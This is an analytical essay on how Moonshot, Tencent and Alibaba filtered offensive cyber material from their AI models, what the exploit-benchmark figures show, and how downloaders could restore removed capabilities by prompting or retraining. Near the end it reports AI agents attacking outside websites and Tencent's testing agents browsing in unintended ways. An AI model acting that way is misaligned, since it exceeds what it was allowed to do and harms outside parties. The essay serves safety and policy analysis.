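Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, with much more computing power spent on post-training and with reinforcement learning run jointly across "hundreds of downstream domains". These included programming, 3D design and financial research.

Some of the material turned out to concern hacking. The News International reports that cyber content and vulnerability-research tasks had found their way into the training data without Moonshot setting out to include them. This is easy to believe, because any large collection of programming work will contain security holes and their repairs. The reports describe the company's response in four steps:

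1. It removed cyber-related text from the mid-training corpus.
2. It removed vulnerability-research tasks from the reinforcement-learning environments.
3. It kept general programming material at both stages.
4. It compared the result with a similar version that had not gone through these steps.

The list does not include pretraining, so K3.1 Pro keeps whatever K3 learned about hacking from its original web text and code. Moonshot could only have changed that by training a new base model.

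The filter also seems to cover only cyber data. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026), The Indian Express and The News International all describe the removed material as cyber data, and none mentions biology or chemistry. Moonshot certainly did not remove biology in general. K3.1 Pro scored 80.6% on the biology benchmark BioMysteryBench, close to the 81.9% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to a results table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. But Moonshot could have applied a narrow filter on dangerous pathogens without changing that score.

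Maier rightly calls the cyber section of the announcement unusually frank for a model launch, since few developers measure an ability in order to report that they reduced it. But the coverage doesn't explain how Moonshot identified cyber material, which material it chose to remove, or how much it removed.

### What the drop from 90.5% to 81.0% shows

Moonshot's internal benchmark xdev-bench-hard requires a model to find and exploit software vulnerabilities in a controlled environment. The version without the filter scored 90.5% and the released model scored 81.0%.

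The score fell by 9.5 percentage points, about a tenth of its original value, while the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. Which of these matters more depends on what the attacker is doing. Suppose an attack needs four exploits in a row, each succeeds independently at the benchmark rate, and the attacker gets one attempt at each. The unfiltered model completes the attack 67% of the time and the filtered model 43%. But if the attacker can try each exploit twice, the filtered model succeeds at each one 96% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered model on a single try. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that lacks some piece of knowledge will fail every time, so retries would help less than this. Still, the filter would most hinder an attacker who must avoid failed attempts, and would do little to stop one working in private on a copy of the target software.

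The benchmark also appears to be very small. IT之家's table gives two more scores on it, 85.7% for an October revision of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 57.1% for Z.ai's GLM-5.3. All four scores match whole numbers out of 21 (12, 17, 18 and 19). The test therefore probably has 21 problems, or a multiple of 21, and the filter's entire measured effect may be a difference of two problems.

A difference of two problems could easily be luck. If the filter had no effect and six failures fell at random across two runs of 21 problems, the filtered model would have four or more of them about a third of the time. Moonshot may have run each problem several times, which would make the result firmer, but the published figures don't show this. The result fits the reasonable expectation that removing attack practice lowers attack ability, but it is a poor guide to how large the reduction is.

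The test may also understate the effect, because a model that already solves 19 of 21 problems has almost no room to score higher, even if it is much better at the hardest exploits. Paired scores on ExploitGym, where K3.1 Pro completes only about a fifth of the tasks, would have been more informative.

Readers also can't tell how much the filter lowered K3.1 Pro's ordinary ability. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, just behind Opus 5.5's 66.4%. But IT之家's table has no column for the unfiltered version, which might have scored 66% or 75%. If the filter lowered ability little or not at all, other developers would have a strong reason to copy it, and Moonshot would gain from publishing the comparison.

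The Indian Express and ABC Color noted at launch that nobody outside Moonshot had verified the cyber results. Outsiders have been able to test them since 4 November, when Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face as promised, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Soon afterwards, Agent Arena, which ranks models using signals from real users' sessions, placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall, based on more than 17,500 sessions. This ranking measures general usefulness and doesn't test hacking. Moonshot has not released the unfiltered version, so outsiders cannot repeat the most important comparison, between the filtered and unfiltered models.

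### Why the filtered model still beats its predecessor

The Indian Express reports that K3.1 Pro outperformed K3 on the internal test even after the filtering. Other benchmarks suggest the improvement was large.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, October revision | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 32% | 74.7% | 54.4% | None listed | 100% |
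| ExploitGym | 8.1% | 20.7% | 15.0% | None listed | 42.4% |
| xdev-bench-hard | Lower than K3.1 Pro | 81.0% | 57.1% | 85.7% | None listed |

K3's scores come from other testers. UK AISI and CAISI measured its ExploitBench score in July, and Z.ai reported that it completed 70 of 869 ExploitGym tasks. Differences in set-up could account for part of the gap, especially on ExploitGym, where Z.ai adjusted the time limits. They are unlikely to account for all of it, because K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score on both tests.

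The most likely explanation is that programming skill carries over to hacking. Someone writing an exploit has to read unfamiliar code, run it, study how it crashes, change one thing and try again, perhaps hundreds of times. A model can practise all of this on harmless tasks. In Agent Arena, Kimi K3 was 4.5% below the average model in how reliably it ran commands on a computer, while K3.1 Pro was 7.9% above it. That improvement helps attackers as much as programmers. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss suggested that such models fail at hacking mostly because they manage long tasks badly, and Moonshot's reinforcement learning targeted that weakness.

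The filter may also have missed some of the hacking material, since a task labelled as debugging can teach much the same skills as one labelled as vulnerability research. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from leftover hacking tasks and how much from ordinary programming. The difference matters to anyone planning a filter, because better classifiers would catch the leftover tasks, but preventing the gain from ordinary programming would require making the model a worse programmer.

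Moonshot said it aimed to avoid extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and by its own figures it met that goal. On ExploitBench, K3.1 Pro scored below Astra and two Anthropic models, Fable 5.1 (83.0%) and Opus 5.5 (91.0%). According to ABC Color, Moonshot concedes that the model can still identify security flaws, though less well than other advanced models. But Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, writes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro is only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark.

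The goal also compares K3.1 Pro with closed models, but the comparison that matters for an open release is with the best unguarded model already available. K3.1 Pro leads GLM-5.3 by about 20 points on ExploitBench. On Moonshot's internal test, however, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash solved one more problem than K3.1 Pro, if the test does have 21 problems. Judging by that test, the filter may have stopped Moonshot from releasing the best open exploit writer, but an attacker could have downloaded DeepSeek's model instead.

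### What Tencent removed from Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, the same day Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. The Straits Times lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing among the subjects Tencent filtered out. The company kept defensive material, such as how to identify and help fix software flaws.

Tencent's filter differs from Moonshot's, which removed vulnerability research from the practice tasks. Attackers have to find a flaw before they can exploit it, so Hy4 should retain an ability they need, and a person who understands a repair can often work out the flaw it fixed. Companies can also use Hy4 to check their own software, a benefit that Moonshot's broader filter reduces more, at least on paper. Tencent also excluded reverse engineering, working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders do this constantly when they examine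 malware, so the exclusion makes Hy4 less useful to them.

Tencent says its own security specialists tested Hy4 and found no sign of "higher risks" in helping users break into software or get around security protections. The reports don't specify the baseline for that comparison. If Tencent meant higher than the risks other open models already posed, that standard was fairly easy to meet by November, because GLM-5.3 was already available. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards*, which relays a report by Turkey's Anadolu Agency, adds that the conclusion applied to "the tested areas". Neither account includes a score or a comparison with an unfiltered Hy4.

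Tencent said its tests showed that Hy4 could not make harmful biology experiments meaningfully easier. According to UA.News, Tencent also said that Hy4 has substantial knowledge of biology but is weaker than some of the most advanced models at designing open-ended experiments. The reports mention no filter for biological data.

Together, these statements suggest that Tencent did not filter biology broadly, and that its reassurance depends on the model being mediocre at experimental work. This limitation protects against a novice who needs a plan from start to finish, but less against a trained biologist who already has a plan and wants answers to specific questions. The limitation is also temporary, since developers are working hard to make models better at research.

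Tencent promised to publish the weights and a safety test report after the launch. News coverage since then doesn't clearly show that either has appeared, although Tencent could have posted them without attracting attention. Until the report is out, readers have only Tencent's word for its safety claims.

Tencent published the weights of an earlier version, Hy4 preview, in August under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people alter and redistribute them. The preview's model card has no safety section and mentions no filter. Tencent writes in the card that it built training data with its own experts, including security experts, around their daily work. That work could well include penetration testing, one of the subjects Tencent excluded in November. Either Tencent changed its approach between the two versions, or the security data was defensive from the start and the card didn't mention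 it.

If the preview was unfiltered, the November filter protects people less than it appears to, because an attacker can start from the preview. The preview is already good at programming. In a blind comparison, 163 Tencent employees rated its work on 203 engineering tasks slightly above that of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Tencent ran the comparison itself, but the result suggests that the preview is close to the best open models of the summer.

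If Tencent publishes the final weights, testers could also compare them with the preview to measure how much Hy4 improved between August and November at ordinary programming and at writing exploits. A large gain in programming with little or no gain in exploit writing would be good evidence that the filter worked. If both improved together, Hy4 would have repeated the pattern of K3.1 Pro.

### How a downloader can get round a filter

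Anyone who downloads a filtered model can supply the missing material in the prompt or through further training. Supplying it in the prompt is easy with K3.1 Pro, which accepts up to a million tokens at a time, enough for several books.

A downloader can also repeat the stages Moonshot filtered, mid-training and reinforcement learning, because both start from a model that has already been pretrained. Z.ai's large gains in exploitation from post-training alone imply that leaving out attack practice withholds a valuable capability. They also imply that someone with enough computing power and practice tasks can restore it, and public collections of known vulnerabilities could supply the tasks.

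Computing power is the main obstacle to undoing the filter. IT之家 calculates that K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to four bits, which is far more than a home computer can handle. Retraining takes much more hardware than running the model. A lone hacker is therefore unlikely to undo the filter, but a state agency or a well-funded criminal group might.

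Metro Libre reports that the licence permits people to modify, retrain and redistribute the model. Under its two conditions, companies that sell access to the model and earn more than $20 million a year need a separate agreement with Moonshot, and very large products have to display the model's name. Neither condition concerns misuse, whereas Z.ai requires a security review of the largest companies that want to host GLM-5.3.

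Biology may be a better subject for filtering. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on text with material related to biological threats removed. The filtered models did poorly on questions about that material and showed no loss of other abilities. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training on up to 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, filtering withstood this far better than safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models could still use the information when the researchers supplied it in the prompt.

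The result makes sense because much of the danger in biology lies in specific facts. Developers can remove papers on making a particular virus more transmissible and still keep most of what a biology degree covers. Hacking depends much more on a general skill that programmers also need. But the experiment used small models, and a model hundreds of times larger may be able to infer more from the textbooks that remain. One reason for concern is that the much larger gpt-oss still scored close to the Chinese models on biology tests despite OpenAI's filter.

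O'Brien and colleagues got their result by filtering pretraining text, so a developer that wants the same protection has to decide to filter before it begins pretraining, its most expensive training run.

### Alibaba's decision to keep the weights

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched on 16 November, combines a filter with closed weights. Ding and Anderson write that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot all had weaker offensive and better defensive abilities, and that only Alibaba withheld its flagship's weights.

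| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hy4 | Qwen4-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber material removed | Cyber text in mid-training; vulnerability research in practice tasks | Exploit development, reverse engineering, penetration testing | Offensive material, details not reported |
| Reported effect of the filter | 90.5% to 81.0% on an internal test | No figure reported | No figure reported |
| Biology | No filter reported | No filter reported; internal tests only | No filter reported |
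| Weights | Published 4 November | Promised at launch | Withheld |

Closed weights address the problems that a filter can't, because nobody outside Alibaba can freely retrain Qwen4-Max and the company keeps the controls of a hosted service. Filtering is still useful because hosted safeguards can fail, as DeepSeek's did in FAR.AI's tests, and a model with less knowledge of hazardous subjects does less damage when that happens.

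Alibaba sells access to its best model, which gives it a commercial reason to stop giving that model away, so the decision shouldn't be treated as purely a safety measure. Outsiders can't tell from the decision which reason came first. Alibaba continued to publish smaller models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B in December, which is consistent with either motive.

### Whether the draft export controls caused these moves

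Ding and Anderson describe the three companies' models as "following" the Commerce Ministry's draft ban on exporting offensive AI tools. The public did learn of the draft before the models, but that order doesn't show that the draft caused the changes, and the companies would have needed different amounts of time to make them.

Moonshot had the least time to respond to the draft controls. The Indian Express reported the launch on 24 October and said that China had proposed the controls the week before. Constantin (2026) had reported the launch on the 23rd in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Between the proposal and the launch, Moonshot would have had to find the cyber material, remove it from two stages of training, put a model with 2.8 trillion weights through its largest post-training run yet, and test it on more than 40 benchmarks. This is hardly possible,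 so Moonshot almost certainly decided to filter before the draft became public. Officials may have told companies about their plans in advance, but the press accounts don't report that they did. The draft could have influenced how prominently Moonshot announced the filter, since an announcement can be changed in a day or two.

Tencent had about two and a half weeks, in which a company could perhaps redo a short final stage of training. The draft therefore can't be ruled out as a cause, but removing several subjects and testing the result in that time would have been a rush. Tencent's filter doesn't match the draft well either. According to The Indian Express, the draft would also restrict AI-assisted tools for discovering vulnerabilities, yet Tencent deliberately kept Hy4's training in finding flaws. Moonshot's filter, which removed vulnerability research, matches the draft better, but its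 timing makes it the least likely of the three to have been a response.

Alibaba's example best supports the press account. It had about a month to decide, and a company can choose to withhold weights as late as the day before a launch. If the draft might treat putting a "world-leading" model online as an export, waiting would be the cautious choice. Moonshot did the opposite at about the same time and published K3.1 Pro's weights while the ministry's proposal was still a draft.

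All three companies had other reasons to act. Z.ai had already delayed GLM-5.3 for a security review in August, two months before the draft, after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked outside websites. Tencent had an embarrassing incident in October. Sunil and Baptista (2026) report for Reuters that agents the company used to test other developers' models had browsed the web in ways it did not intend, and that researchers said agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Alibaba's map service. Tencent said its Hunyuan models were not responsible and promised tighter controls. Officials in Beijing and developers were both watching these incidents, which may well have prompted both the ministry's proposal and the companies' filters.
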